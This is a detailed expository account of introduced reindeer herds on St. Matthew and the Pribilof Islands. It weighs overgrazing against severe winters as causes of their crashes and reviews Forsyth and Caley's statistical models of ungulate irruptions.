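Retellings often add that the island could support about 1,670 reindeer, which would make the peak herd 3.6 times too large. This number appears with a graph on Wikimedia Commons, Saudibert97 (2016), *St. Matthew Island Reindeer Population*, which both the English and the Japanese Wikipedia have used. The caption attributes the number to unnamed "recent estimates" based on the size of the island and cites Klein's 1968 paper, but the number does not appear in that paper.

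The paper quotes a grazing density of 13 reindeer per square mile, about 5 per square kilometer, which another researcher had proposed in 1951 for lichen woodland in Labrador. Multiplying this density by St. Matthew's 332 square kilometers gives 1,666. The figure probably came from this calculation, although its author didn't record one. If so, it applies an estimate for a forest in eastern Canada to a windswept island in the Bering Sea.

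The estimated capacity varies widely with the density and land area assumed. Klein also quotes an older guideline of 16 to 18 reindeer per square mile, which would allow 2,050 to 2,300 animals, but notes that its proposer later thought it too high for most ranges. Perhaps half of St. Matthew is nearly bare rock rubble, and excluding that land reduces the Labrador figure to about 830. *Note to File* (Lee, 2023), a web page that reprints Klein's paper, gives a capacity below 900 without naming a source.

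The herd's history suggests that 1,670 is too high a limit for reindeer living on lichen. The herd had only 1,350 animals in 1957, when Klein and Whisenhant found lichen already almost gone from much of the winter range. A herd living on sedge, grass and willow might have had a higher limit, but nobody measured how many animals those plants could feed through a winter. The herd had plainly outgrown its lichen supply, but nobody knows by how much.

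### What Miller, Barry and Calvert found in the old counts

Miller and colleagues accept that the reindeer had stripped the lichen and that a shortage of food would eventually have reduced the herd, but they deny that it had begun to do so by 1963. Their strongest point is about the calves.

Klein's 1968 paper attributes the 1957 ratio of 75 calves per 100 cows to a sample of 910 animals. But nobody had separated cows from yearlings in that sample, so the ratio can't be calculated from it. The figure almost certainly came from a smaller sample of 219 animals, which contained 75 calves and 99 cows. Klein and Whisenhant had called the share of calves in the smaller sample "probably biased". That sample came from small bands, mostly mothers with their calves, while barren cows and most yearlings stayed in larger groups. They estimated that the whole herd had 280 calves and 470 cows, or 60 calves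 per 100 cows, the same ratio Klein reported for 1963.

The corrected figure still depends partly on the biased sample, because Klein and Whisenhant used that sample to estimate the number of yearlings and then subtracted to get the number of cows. If yearlings made up a quarter of the animals other than bulls, instead of a fifth, there were fewer cows and the 1957 ratio was about 64, which is still much closer to 60 than to 75. Miller and colleagues are right that the counts show no clear fall in births.

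The yearling counts are harder to interpret. Klein's 1963 sample had 26 yearlings per 100 cows, which would mean few calves had survived the previous winter. The 241 skeletons he aged and sexed in 1966 had 65 yearlings per 100 cows. Both numbers describe the same generation, so at least one is badly wrong. Miller and colleagues doubt both and settle on a value in between, similar to the one for 1957. That is reasonable, since by Klein's method 65 yearlings per 100 cows would imply yearly growth of 41%, more than 60 calves per 100 cows could produce. But a value between two contradictory numbers is weak evidence that nothing had changed since 1957.

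The skeletons also suggest that the herd was young, since 72% of the animals were one to three years old. Skeletons normally overrepresent the old and the weak, but almost every animal in this herd died, so they are close to a fair sample. A herd in long decline would have had few young animals. However, a herd that had grown quickly until 1962 would still have been young in 1963, even if it had just stopped growing.

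### Was the herd still growing at 28% a year?

The argument that food was not yet limiting the herd relies heavily on the 28% growth rate. Miller and colleagues add that growth may not have slowed since the early years. The first animals were mostly young females. If every female had a calf in each of the first two years and none died, the herd would have grown by 83% and then 68%, reaching 89 animals in 1946. Steady growth of 28% a year from then on would give about 1,350 in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963.

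But a six-year average can hide a late slowdown. The herd would also have reached 6,000 if it had grown by about 31% a year for five years and then by Klein's 17% in the sixth.

Growth of 28% a year also fits poorly with the calf counts. In the summer of 1957 there were an estimated 280 calves and 1,070 older animals. The older ones had all been alive the summer before, so even if none had died, the herd had grown by at most 26% in a year. The skeletons imply a similar ceiling of 25 to 27% for 1963. Either calves were more common between the two surveys, or one of the totals is wrong. If the 1963 total is right and the herd grew by 25% a year, there must have been about 1,570 reindeer in 1957, some 220 more than Klein and Whisenhant estimated.

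Even 17% growth would be fast for a herd supposedly near starvation, so the claim that births had collapsed is still unsupported. But the surveys are too rough to rule out a slowdown in growth.

The 1957 survey shows the risk of reading too much into such numbers. Klein and Whisenhant thought the share of calves might mean the herd had already passed its period of fastest growth. But over the next six years the herd added more than three times as many animals as in the previous thirteen.

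### Thin animals and sudden deaths

Miller and colleagues give less weight to the fall in body size. They point out that the samples were small, that Klein published averages without a measure of variation, and that the 1963 animals weighed about as much as reindeer on the Alaskan mainland, which live and breed normally. The protein in their stomachs was also adequate. These are fair points about summer health, but they don't show how long the animals could have lasted without food in winter. A smaller reindeer usually carries less fat, and it loses heat faster for its weight.

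They also write that two calves were pregnant in 1963, which they take as a sign that food was still good. But Klein's paper reports only that two females more than a year old had ovarian scars suggesting they had conceived as calves, in earlier years, and Klein warned that he might have misjudged their ages.

They argue more broadly that a food shortage takes years to progress from lost calves to dead adults. They know of no effect of crowding that could kill more than half of a herd in the first year of a decline. On St. Paul, a herd that depleted its lichen took twelve years to dwindle. The St. Matthew herd had not even reached the stage at which growth levels off in the standard description of an irruption.

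This goes too far as a general rule, because a fast-growing herd can use up the last of its stored food within a year, as in the worked example. But it is more plausible on St. Matthew, where lichen was not the only food. About 4,700 reindeer must have survived the winter of 1962–63 for the herd to reach 6,000 the next summer. They had very little lichen, but sedge and grass were still spreading. A shortage of plants alone might have killed thousands the following winter, but it is hard to see how it could have left only about 50 alive.

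### Caribou that crashed without crowding

Miller and colleagues compare St. Matthew with Bathurst Island in the Canadian High Arctic, where severe winters nearly wiped out an uncrowded herd of Peary caribou in the 1990s.

| Island | Winter | Animals per square kilometer beforehand | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathurst | 1973–74 | 0.04 | 68% |
| Bathurst | 1994–95 | 0.18 | 30% |
| Bathurst | 1995–96 | 0.11 | 78% |
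| Bathurst | 1996–97 | 0.03 | 83% |
| St. Matthew | 1963–64 | 18 | 99% |

Even at their peak population, the Bathurst caribou lived at one hundredth the density of the reindeer on St. Matthew. Their losses make weather a serious possible cause of the St. Matthew crash too.

But the die-offs on Bathurst Island don't show that weather alone could have killed 99% of a herd. In the worst winter there, 17 of every 100 caribou survived, compared with fewer than one in 100 reindeer on St. Matthew. Killing 97% of the Bathurst caribou took three terrible winters in a row, in a much harsher climate. In February 1964, the weather station at Resolute, in the same part of the Arctic, was about 25°C colder than St. Paul. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the cases are not directly comparable, because Peary caribou can cross the sea ice to other islands, while the reindeer had nowhere to go. That could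 explain part of the difference, and so could depleted food.

### The winter of 1963–64

St. Matthew had no weather station in 1964, so Klein's 1968 paper relied on records from St. Paul and Nunivak Island, each about 400 kilometers away. Snow on the ground reached 84 centimeters on St. Paul in February and 122 centimeters on Nunivak in April, the deepest for those months in twenty years of records. That February was the coldest on record at Nunivak and the second coldest at St. Paul.

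Four decades later, Klein returned to the question with two climatologists, John Walsh and Martha Shulski. They combined the St. Paul records with a reanalysis, a computer reconstruction of past weather, and published the result in the magazine *Weatherwise* in 2009. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* gives the main findings. Windstorms were almost constant in February and March 1964. In early February the wind chill stayed below −40°C for a week. On March 13 it fell to −57.5°C, with an air temperature of about −37°C and a wind of 48 kilometers an hour. St. Paul received about 3.6 meters of snow over the season.

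Burgess (2010), in *Mysterious Collapse of Reindeer Blamed on Freak Storms*, a reprint of a WIRED news story, adds that the pressure difference between the strongest storm and the high over Siberia was the largest in 60 years of measurements. The accounts all describe an exceptional winter but differ on some details. The two news stories compare the storms to hurricanes of different strengths, and Miller and colleagues put the season's snowfall at St. Paul at 2.6 meters.

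Judging by the fetuses, the pregnant females died in the same weeks that the storms came. This timing makes weather a more likely trigger than a lack of plants alone, though a starving herd would also be most likely to die in late winter, when its reserves are lowest.

Klein, Walsh and Shulski thought hard crusts on the snow had kept the reindeer from almost all of their "already depleted food resources". So the reconstruction supports Klein's combined explanation as much as Miller's. NASA's *Cold Case File* compares the crash with the deaths of dozens of caribou on Prince Charles Island, in Arctic Canada, in 2016. Satellite measurements showed unusually dense snow there after storms in April, and researchers concluded that the weakened animals could not dig through it. There are no such measurements for St. Matthew. Temperatures at St. Paul crossed the freezing point often enough for rain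 to have fallen and frozen on the ground, but Miller and colleagues write that nobody will ever know whether ice covered St. Matthew's plants.

### The same winter on other islands

The best way to test the weather explanation is to look at other herds in the same winter, and Klein had reports on two. Reindeer on St. Paul survived well, and on Nunivak many died but there was no mass die-off. He concluded that weather could not have been the only cause of the crash on St. Matthew.

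This is the strongest evidence against Miller and colleagues, and their paper does not address it. They argue that if as much snow fell on St. Matthew as on St. Paul, or even considerably less, its depth alone would have killed 99% of the herd. Yet the St. Paul herd survived that snow. The comparison is imperfect, because the storms may have been worse farther north, and St. Paul has tall coastal grass that reindeer can eat in winter. But if the grass saved the St. Paul herd, the food available on an island affected how many reindeer survived the winter.

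Miller and colleagues also argue that the weather determined how many reindeer could survive, regardless of the herd's size. If the snow left enough accessible food for 50 animals, a herd of 1,350, as in 1957, would have lost 96%, still an extreme crash. A herd of 200 would have lost 75%, about as much as the Bathurst caribou in a bad year. On this reasoning, a smaller herd would not have been safe, but the 99% loss depended on the herd having grown to 6,000.

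Overgrazing, as well as weather, probably limited the number of places where the reindeer could find food in winter. In that season, reindeer on St. Matthew fed mainly on ridges and flats that the wind kept nearly free of snow, and they had destroyed the most lichen there. In a winter of deep snow, the little ground they could still reach would have had the least food.

Most likely, the herd would have survived an ordinary winter in 1963–64, perhaps with heavy losses, and the same storms would have killed many reindeer even on untouched lichen. It probably took both overgrazed lichen and storms to kill nearly the whole herd. The surviving evidence can't show how many of the 6,000 deaths each caused.

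### The last reindeer

Of the 42 reindeer alive in 1966, 41 appeared to be female. The only known male had unusually small antlers and was probably infertile. The females' ovaries showed that they had continued to ovulate after the crash, but no calves had been born. Klein suspected that no fertile male had survived the storms. He shot the last male for examination, along with nine females.

On February 6, 1970, a helicopter crew from a Coast Guard icebreaker found 32 reindeer at the island's southeastern corner, the same number that Klein had left. *Winter Observations of Mammals and Birds, St. Matthew Island* (McRoy, Stoker and colleagues, 1971) describes them as large and apparently in good condition, although hard, wind-glazed snow covered the ground. The lichen had hardly begun to recover, but a herd of this size could evidently find enough to eat there in winter, at least when the weather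 was less extreme than in 1964.

Hunger and snow reduced the herd to a few dozen, but it died out because there were no males to breed with. The last female died in 1981 according to USGS's *The Rise and Fall of St. Matthew Reindeer*, or in 1982 according to Klein's later paper. She must have been at least 18 years old.

The lichen has grown back much more slowly than the reindeer removed it. By 1985 it covered about 31% of Klein's plots, up from 13% in 1963, but the new growth was only 18 millimeters deep, compared with 75 on Hall Island. Moss had taken over more than a third of the ground. Most of the regrowth was a brown lichen that reindeer like less than the pale lichens that still dominated Hall Island.

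Klein and Shulski (2009), in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*, compared the islands again in 2005, 41 years after the crash. St. Matthew had 12% as much lichen, living and dead combined, as similar ground on Hall Island, up from 6% in 1985. Full recovery would take almost 300 more years if the lichen kept gaining six percentage points every twenty years, or about 60 if it kept doubling over the same interval. Klein and Shulski attribute some of the delay to a warmer, drier climate with less fog, which lichen needs for moisture. Walsh and Goward estimated that lichen on Hagemeister Island would be thick enough to graze again after 34 to 41 years, but after 41 years St. Matthew was still missing seven-eighths of its lichen.

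## Two reindeer herds on the Pribilof Islands

In 1911 the United States government released 25 reindeer on St. Paul Island and 15 on St. George, two small islands in the southeastern Bering Sea. The reindeer were meant to give the Aleut residents meat in winter, when the fur seals they depended on were away at sea. The St. Paul herd grew for 27 years to more than 2,000 animals, then fell to eight within twelve years. The St. George herd peaked at 222 after eleven years, lost almost three-quarters of its animals in the next four, and stayed small for decades.

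| | St. Paul | St. George |
|---|---|---|
| Area in square kilometers | 107 | 91 |
| Reindeer released in 1911 | 25 | 15 |
| Average yearly growth up to the peak | 18% | 28% |
| Peak | over 2,000 in 1938 | 222 in 1922 |
| Reindeer per square kilometer at the peak | 19.1 | 2.4 |
| Afterwards | 8 in 1950 | 60 in 1926, then mostly 40 to 60 |

Most of the figures up to 1950 come from Scheffer's *The Rise and Fall of a Reindeer Herd* (1951). Those for St. George are less certain because, according to Klein and Shulski, that herd was poorly monitored.

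The islands are a good but imperfect natural experiment. They are about 64 kilometers apart, and in 1911 both had thick lichen and no large grazing animals. But St. George is a few degrees warmer on average, and the usual southern edge of the winter sea ice runs between the two islands. Much of northern St. George is rough lava that reindeer seldom use. The St. George herd also stayed close to the village and the road, which made it easier to hunt.

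### Twelve years of decline on St. Paul

Miller and colleagues give the herd's density and losses for several of the years after 1938. Multiplying the densities by the island's area gives approximate numbers of animals. The third row of the table can be derived from the rows around it.

| Period | Reindeer at the start | Per square kilometer | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–39 | 2,050 | 19.1 | just under 7% |
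| 1939–40 | 1,910 | 17.8 | 36% |
| 1940–47 | 1,220 | 11.4 | 21% on average |
| 1947–50 | 240 | 2.2 | 68% on average |

A shortage of food explains the first part of this decline fairly well. Based on grazing research in northwestern Alaska, Scheffer judged that the herd at its peak was at least three times as large as the range could support, which would put the limit at roughly 680 animals. A herd growing steadily at 18% a year would have passed this number in about 1931, seven years before the peak. When the biologist Ford Wilke visited in November 1942, the lichen was almost gone, and he found none in the stomachs of the reindeer he examined.

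The weather was also bad in those years. Swanson and Barker report in *Assessment of Alaska reindeer populations and range conditions* that midwinter temperatures were below normal from 1938 to 1942, and that many reindeer starved. In the winter of 1940–41, a glaze of ice made grazing difficult. Residents counted 150 carcasses the next spring, about an eighth of the 1940 herd. Most were females and young, so the deaths would also have reduced calf numbers in later years. But this ice can't explain the 36% loss, which happened a year earlier.

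The loss of the lichen probably made ice more dangerous to the herd. Once the lichen was scarce, the reindeer relied heavily on tall sea grass in winter. Scheffer thought there was plenty of this grass and that the herd's survival depended on reaching it. L. J. Palmer, a pioneer of reindeer research in Alaska, had warned that winter rain could freeze into a crust too hard for reindeer to paw through. With the lichen gone, the herd had little else to eat when that happened.

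### The steepest losses came last

At a steady loss of 68% a year, the 240 reindeer of 1947 would have fallen to about 75 in 1948, 24 in 1949 and 8 in 1950. Each animal had eight times as much land in 1947 as in 1939, yet the herd was shrinking almost twice as fast. Competition for food normally eases as a herd gets smaller, unless the plants are disappearing even faster than the animals.

Miller and colleagues conclude that weather was driving the decline by then, most likely through wind-packed snow and ice. They infer this mainly from the speed of the losses, and continuous weather records for St. Paul begin only in 1949.

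The growth of a second herd is better evidence that the island still had enough food. In 1951, when only two reindeer remained, 31 more arrived from Nunivak Island. The new herd reached about 700 by 1962, growing by an average of about 32% a year, far faster than the first herd had grown on untouched lichen. A plant ecologist who inspected the range in 1952 found it severely overused, so the lichen had not recovered. Grass and other plants must have been enough to feed a small herd in most winters, and they probably were in the late 1940s too.

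Besides bad weather, hunting is another possible cause. Hunters who killed 50 reindeer would have removed 2.5% of a herd of 2,000 but two-thirds of a herd of 75. The last animals may also have included too few fertile males, as happened on St. Matthew. Testing these ideas would require records of how many reindeer people killed and the sex of the survivors.

### Why the St. George herd stayed small

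The St. George herd fell from 222 animals in 1922 to 168 in 1924 and 60 in 1926. It must have crashed in at least one of the last two years, because losing less than 30% in each year would have left more than 82 animals.

Yet the island's lichen remained in good condition, so the herd had not exhausted its food. *Ecological development of a management plan for reindeer* (St. Martin, 2012) supports this with a calculation that the lichen on St. George could sustain 217 reindeer, almost exactly the herd's peak size in 1922. The match is partly luck, because the amount of lichen had probably changed since 1922. But if there was more lichen then, the herd was even further from running out of it.

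Watt and colleagues' stored-food model still fits the St. George counts reasonably well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a herd exhausted its food supply.

Klein and Shulski think that easier hunting on St. George helps explain why the two herds grew so differently. It wouldn't have taken much hunting to keep the St. George herd small after 1926. If 50 reindeer could increase by 28% a year, killing 14 each year would have stopped their growth. Swanson and Barker write that the herd continued to dwindle and disappeared in 1950 because of overhunting. But the cause of the sharp drop between 1924 and 1926 is unknown, and a severe winter could also have produced it.

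Whatever kept the St. George herd small also spared the island's lichen. If 680 reindeer was the right limit for St. Paul and the herd was growing by 18% a year, people could have protected the lichen there by removing about 120 reindeer a year from 1931 on. But nobody had worked out safe herd sizes for such islands when the reindeer arrived, and the agencies in charge were mainly responsible for the seals. In 1914 E. L. Jones, a government fisheries agent, wrote that the reindeer lived mostly on lichen and left the grass alone, and he suggested bringing in cattle to eat the grass.

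### Grazing, climate and the missing lichen

The lichen on St. Paul has not grown back. Klein and Shulski argue that reindeer removed it, and that a changed climate and competing plants now prevent its return.

A legal dispute over seal hunting made it possible to study the islands' old climate. In the 1890s American officials pointed to rocks where lichen had regrown after the seals left as evidence that the seals had declined. Britain disputed the method, and the tribunal's published records preserved both observations of lichen growth and weather data from 1872 to 1883. Macoun, a botanist on the British side, concluded that lichens on the islands' rocks needed at least 20 years to mature and that similar ones on the English coast took at least twice as long.

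Klein and Shulski compared the old weather data with records from 1971 to 2000. The changes below come from adding up their monthly figures for May to September, when most plants and lichens grow.

| May to September on St. Paul | 1872–83 | 1971–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total precipitation | 386 mm | 262 mm |
| Days with precipitation | 124 | 79 |
| Average temperature | 5.7°C | 6.4°C |

Fog has probably become less common too, although nobody measured it the same way in both periods. Drier air slows lichen growth, but rooted plants can draw water from the soil, and warmer summers help them grow.

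The timing suggests that grazing, more than climate, destroyed the lichen. It was nearly gone by 1942, more than thirty years before the region warmed abruptly in the mid-1970s. St. George provides even stronger evidence, because it is warmer than St. Paul but kept its lichen while it had few reindeer. Swanson and Barker rated its winter lichen range as excellent in 1991.

Climate probably matters more for the recovery. Lupine, wild celery and sedges spread over the ground the reindeer had stripped and now shade out new lichen. In the 1960s someone fenced off a plot on St. Paul. When Klein photographed it in 2005, tall plants grew densely on both sides of the fence, and the lichen had not come back on either. A single plot can't show how much was due to shade and how much to drier summers. But it suggests that removing the reindeer would not be enough, and Klein and Shulski consider a full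 recovery unlikely even without them.

### Reindeer that live on grass and roots

The second St. Paul herd has lasted for decades without the food that supported the first one's growth. It lost about 40% of its animals in the winter of 1962–63, when it was only a third as dense as the first herd had been in 1938. Miller and colleagues call this a crash. Klein and Shulski write that the herd's large drops since 1951 have followed both deliberate culls and icy winters, so the cause of the 1962–63 loss is uncertain.

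The St. Paul herd survived the storms of early 1964 well, but by then it had probably shrunk to about 420 animals, or 4 per square kilometer, compared with 18 on St. Matthew. Having fewer competitors may have helped the St. Paul reindeer as much as having tall grass to eat.

The island had about 450 to 550 reindeer in 1979. A survey that November found them digging into the soil for the roots of wild celery and related plants. They had also dug up and eaten willow roots. Moss made up 40% of the stomach contents of two animals. By 1991 the herd numbered 600, and Swanson and Barker credit hunting with keeping it fairly stable.

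The herd had about 400 reindeer in early 2017, according to *No Lichen, No Problem* (2017), a report by KUCB, a radio station in the Aleutian Islands. Greg Finstad, who ran the reindeer research program at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, found the animals still living on grass and roots. The grass was wearing down their teeth faster than usual, but they were unusually large and looked very healthy. Finstad took this as a sign that reindeer elsewhere could adapt to a warmer climate. Mark Boyce, an ecologist at the University of Alberta, objected that one island herd is a very small sample and that most herds have been declining. Rooted plants also grow more vigorously on the Pribilofs than farther north on St. Matthew, so herds in colder places may have less to eat if the lichen runs out.

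Since 1951 the St. Paul herd has never been much larger than a third of the 1938 peak. Grass, roots and other plants have fed up to about 6.5 reindeer per square kilometer, while the first herd reached 19 by also eating lichen that had built up. Umnak Island, in the Aleutians, is a rough check. Surveyors found no land there likely to produce much lichen, but in 1990 it had about 4.5 reindeer per square kilometer of grazed land, living mostly on green plants, kelp and moss. Neither figure is a firm upper limit, because hunting has held down the St. Paul herd and some of the Umnak reindeer were reportedly in poor condition.

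Active management on St. Paul is recent. According to another report by the same station, KUCB (2017), the island's tribal government had previously done little more than issue hunting permits, but had begun to try different hunting seasons and harvest strategies because other food sources were declining.

### The second herd on St. George

St. George received new reindeer in 1980, though accounts of their origin differ. Klein and Shulski, citing Swanson and Barker, write that the reindeer came from St. Paul and joined the last of the old herd. But Swanson and Barker write that the old herd had died out by 1950 and that the newcomers were 15 reindeer from Umnak.

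The herd grew to 100 by 1991, 290 in 2007 and 320 in 2008. By 2008 it was 44% larger than the first herd at its peak and 47% above the 217 animals that St. Martin estimated the lichen could support. When Klein visited in 2001, reindeer had heavily grazed and shattered the lichen in the south of the island, while the lava fields in the north showed little sign of use. The number of calves per 100 cows still rose from 48 to 57 between 2007 and 2008. This herd kept growing after it had outgrown its estimated lichen supply, as the first herd on St. Paul did in the 1930s.

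## How often introduced grazing animals overshoot

The herds on St. Matthew and St. Paul are famous because they collapsed, so they are not evidence of how often introduced herds collapse. For decades ecologists treated irruption as the normal course for introduced herds, based mostly on single striking cases. In 2006 Forsyth and Caley applied the same statistical test to seven herds, and six fitted the irruptive pattern.

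### From Leopold to Caughley

The American wildlife ecologist Aldo Leopold wrote in 1943 that when a herd reaches new range, or people stop hunting it, its numbers climb to a peak, crash and then grow to a steady level below the peak. J. T. Holloway reached a similar view in 1950 from red deer in the forests of southern New Zealand. According to *Controls on the Population Dynamics of Invading Mammals* (Forsyth 2006), Holloway thought the deer ate their preferred plants first, outgrew their food supply and began to starve, and that their density then settled at a level that depended on how fast the food plants grew back.

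In 1964 Thane Riney extended the idea to large plant-eating mammals in general and divided the sequence into stages, based on changes in both the animals and the vegetation. Graeme Caughley objected that the two do not change in step, and redefined the stages by the herd's growth rate alone. The herd grows during the "initial increase," stays near its peak during the "initial stabilization," shrinks during the "decline," and fluctuates around a steady level during the "postdecline." Riney and Caughley also expected the herd's size to swing above and below that level by smaller and smaller amounts before settling there. Leopold's version does not include these shrinking swings.

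In *Eruption of Ungulate Populations, with Emphasis on Himalayan Thar in New Zealand* (Caughley, 1970), Caughley tested the stages on Himalayan tahr, which had spread north and south along New Zealand's Southern Alps from a release point near Mount Cook. A full irruption of tahr takes about 50 years, too long for one researcher to watch, so he compared places at different distances from the release point. He used areas that tahr had reached recently to represent the early stages and areas they had occupied longest to represent the late ones.

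Caughley used the ages of females shot at each site to work out death rates, and from those, growth rates. The herd was growing by about 14% a year where he expected the initial increase and by about 1% where he expected the stabilization. Most of the difference came from deaths in the first year of life, and changes in the birth rate mattered less. Kidney fat also followed the predicted order, highest during the increase and lowest during the decline, although the samples for the last two stages had at most 27 animals each. A later analysis of 4,789 tahr shot between 1972 and 1976 supported the prediction about fat.

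The evidence for the decline was weaker. Forsyth points out that Caughley had no growth rate for a declining herd, and that a herd growing smoothly to its limit would also grow fast at first and then hardly at all. Caughley's method also assumes that the valleys differed only in how long tahr had lived there.

Red deer elsewhere in New Zealand provide better evidence that crowding reduced each animal's food. Their carcasses were heaviest in the most recently established population, and carcass weights rose again after commercial hunters cut deer numbers by more than 90% in 15 years. But deer can get lighter as a herd fills its range even if the herd never exceeds what the range can support, so these weights don't show that the deer overshot.

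### The Kaibab deer

The mule deer herd of the Kaibab Plateau, near the Grand Canyon in Arizona, is for many readers the standard example of an irruption. Leopold studied deer there, and Nautilus' *What the Deer Are Telling Us* describes his theory that killing off wolves and cougars would let deer multiply until they stripped the high forests.

Caughley reviewed the reported irruptions of hoofed animals and concluded that a change in food or habitat usually starts them and overgrazing ends them. He thought the Kaibab irruption probably fitted this pattern too, and that people who attributed it to the loss of predators had overstated the evidence.

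Forsyth and Caley cite this as the classic refutation of a "supposed irruption" and as a warning that people are tempted to pick data that support their favorite theory. In his own, milder summary, Caughley disputed the cause but still counted the Kaibab as an eruption.

His objection still allows for predators to have an effect on deer. Krebs reports that woodland caribou on predator-free islands in Lake Superior live at about 100 times the density of caribou on the nearby mainland. On the Kaibab, a rise in deer numbers after people killed predators could have had another cause, and the records were too weak to tell the possible causes apart.

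### Four equations

Forsyth and Caley wrote four equations so they could compare herds without judging graphs by eye. Each equation calculates next year's herd size, N(t+1), from this year's, N(t).

The theta-logistic has no overshoot at realistic growth rates:

N(t+1) = N(t) × exp(r[1 − (N(t)/K)^θ])

As before, r is the growth rate with plenty of food and K is the carrying capacity. The exponent θ sets how suddenly crowding slows growth. At θ = 1 the growth rate per animal falls steadily as the herd grows, while at high values of θ it hardly falls until the herd is close to K.

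The second equation is a yearly form of the delayed logistic, in which the brake depends on the herd T years earlier:

N(t+1) = N(t) × exp(r[1 − N(t−T)/K])

The other two equations are new. They add a surplus, S, which is the extra number of animals that accumulated food can support at the start. The surplus runs down to zero in year t_K. In the Leopold model, up to that year,

N(t+1) = N(t) × exp(r[1 − N(t)/(K + S(1 − t/t_K))])

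and afterwards the herd follows the ordinary logistic. The Caughley model is the same except that N(t−T) replaces N(t) inside the brackets. The delay deepens the crash and produces the shrinking swings that Riney and Caughley expected.

Fitting the Leopold model to the reindeer of St. George Island gives r = 0.422, K = 45, S = 500 and t_K = 15. With these values, the island can support 545 animals at first, and that number falls by about 33 a year. Starting from 15 reindeer, the modeled herd peaks at about 240 in year 10 and falls to about 60 by year 16, losing at most 40% in any one year. The counted herd peaked at 222 in year 11.

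The surplus in these equations declines with time regardless of how many animals are grazing, so ten animals use it up as fast as two hundred would. Forsyth and Caley call this simplistic but sufficient for comparing the models. It limits what a good fit can prove, because the equations would fit equally well if something other than grazing had steadily lowered the number of animals the land could hold.

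### Choosing and fitting the herds

Forsyth and Caley set three criteria for a good test. A record should contain at least 20 yearly estimates, starting from the animals' introduction. Hunters and predatory mammals should not have taken any of the animals. Each estimate should come from a complete count, so that counting errors are small compared with real changes.

Only the ibex (a wild goat) in the Swiss National Park met all three. People released seven there in 1920, and observers counted the herd almost every year until 1989. Hunters took some of the reindeer on the Pribilof Islands, and polar bears occasionally killed reindeer in a herd on Svalbard. The record for domestic sheep in western New South Wales, Australia, runs from 1860 to 1957, but wild dogs and foxes ate some of the sheep, people harvested others, and the counts may be less accurate. Caughley had cited these sheep in 1987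 as evidence of a typical irruption, and Forsyth and Caley tested the sheep data first.

The last two herds, the bighorn sheep of Ram Mountain in Alberta and the red deer in the north of the Scottish island of Rum, were already established. People had kept their numbers low by removing animals, then largely stopped. Caughley had predicted that such herds would overshoot less, because earlier generations had already eaten the accumulated food.

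For each herd and model, the researchers searched for the parameter values that made the recorded counts most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. They treated every mismatch between the model and the counts as counting error, limited r to biologically sensible values, and tried whole numbers of years for T and t_K. They fixed θ at 1 except in the theta-logistic model.

They then ranked the models by the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that penalizes each extra adjustable value:

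AICc = −2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

L is the likelihood of the counts under the model, k is the number of adjustable values, and n is the number of counts. Lower scores are better. Forsyth and Caley considered a model well supported if its score was within two points of the best. The table gives each model's distance from the best score.

| Herd | Theta-logistic | Delayed logistic | Leopold | Caughley |
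|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, New South Wales | 62.90 | 48.57 | 4.31 | 0 |
| Ibex, Swiss National Park | 21.57 | 0 | 10.86 | 4.72 |
| Reindeer, St. George | 36.32 | 26.20 | 0 | 3.04 |
| Reindeer, St. Paul | 43.97 | 0 | 8.14 | 4.85 |
| Reindeer, Svalbard | 43.91 | 31.37 | 0 | no fit |
| Bighorn sheep, Ram Mountain | 4.44 | 0.17 | 0 | 5.36 |
| Red deer, Rum | 0.19 | 0 | 2.81 | no fit |

### Six herds out of seven

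| Herd | Preferred model | Growth rate r | Carrying capacity K | Lag in years | Years to exhaust the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, New South Wales | Caughley | 0.171 | 6.27 million | 3 | 39 |
| Ibex, Swiss National Park | delayed logistic | 0.138 | 200 | 8 | – |
| Reindeer, St. George | Leopold | 0.422 | 45 | – | 15 |
| Reindeer, St. Paul | delayed logistic | 0.194 | 343 | 12 | – |
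| Reindeer, Svalbard | Leopold | 0.296 | 96 | – | 16 |
| Bighorn sheep, Ram Mountain | delayed logistic | 0.085 | 86 | 9 | – |
| Red deer, Rum | theta-logistic or delayed logistic | 0.059 or 0.057 | 310 or 323 | none or 5 | – |

Forsyth and Caley counted every model as irruptive except the theta-logistic, which describes smooth growth to a fixed limit. They concluded that six of the seven herds had irrupted, all except the red deer on Rum. For the five herds introduced to new range, the theta-logistic was more than 20 points behind the best model, which means it fits them very poorly.

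The fitted values matter more than which model scored best. For the red deer, the delayed logistic scored slightly better than the theta-logistic, but the product of its growth rate and lag is only 0.29, which is in the range where a population approaches its limit smoothly. The same product is about 1.1 for the ibex and 0.8 for the bighorn sheep, enough for an overshoot followed by shrinking swings, and 2.3 for the St. Paul reindeer, enough for lasting cycles.

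The ibex record is the cleanest and shows no sign of a separate surplus. The Caughley model fitted it exactly as well as the delayed logistic did, and ranked lower only because the comparison penalized its two extra adjustable values. An eight-year lag could still reflect slow changes in the vegetation.

For the herds that a surplus model fit best, the estimated size of the surplus is hard to take literally. Forsyth and Caley rejected the Leopold model for the bighorn sheep because it required a surplus large enough for 43,281 animals on a mountain with an estimated limit of about 100. The Svalbard surplus of 3,830 is also about forty times the carrying capacity. The food limit hardly affects a herd's growth while the herd is small, so it is hard to estimate from the counts how much food there was at first.

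The more serious problem is St. George, where the fitted surplus ran out in 15 years but the lichen stayed in good condition. According to Forsyth, hunters killed 10 to 22% of the counted herd each year from 1918 to 1926, a period that includes both the peak and the steep fall. None of the four equations includes hunting, so the falling surplus may partly reflect those kills.

### Limits of the test

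Forsyth and Caley acknowledge that none of the studies behind the seven records had measured food. Their test can therefore detect a boom followed by a fall, but it can't confirm that the animals caused the fall by depleting their food. They also left out weather, although they thought that adding rainfall might improve the fit for the sheep and the ibex. In New South Wales, farmers' decisions about when to sell or slaughter sheep would also have affected the numbers.

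Several records were short. The bighorn sheep and red deer records cover 17 years each, and an irruption of large animals usually takes at least 20. Only the 98-year sheep record was long enough to favor the Caughley model over the Leopold model. The St. Paul record ends with eight reindeer, so its fitted carrying capacity of 343 implies a recovery that never happened in that herd.

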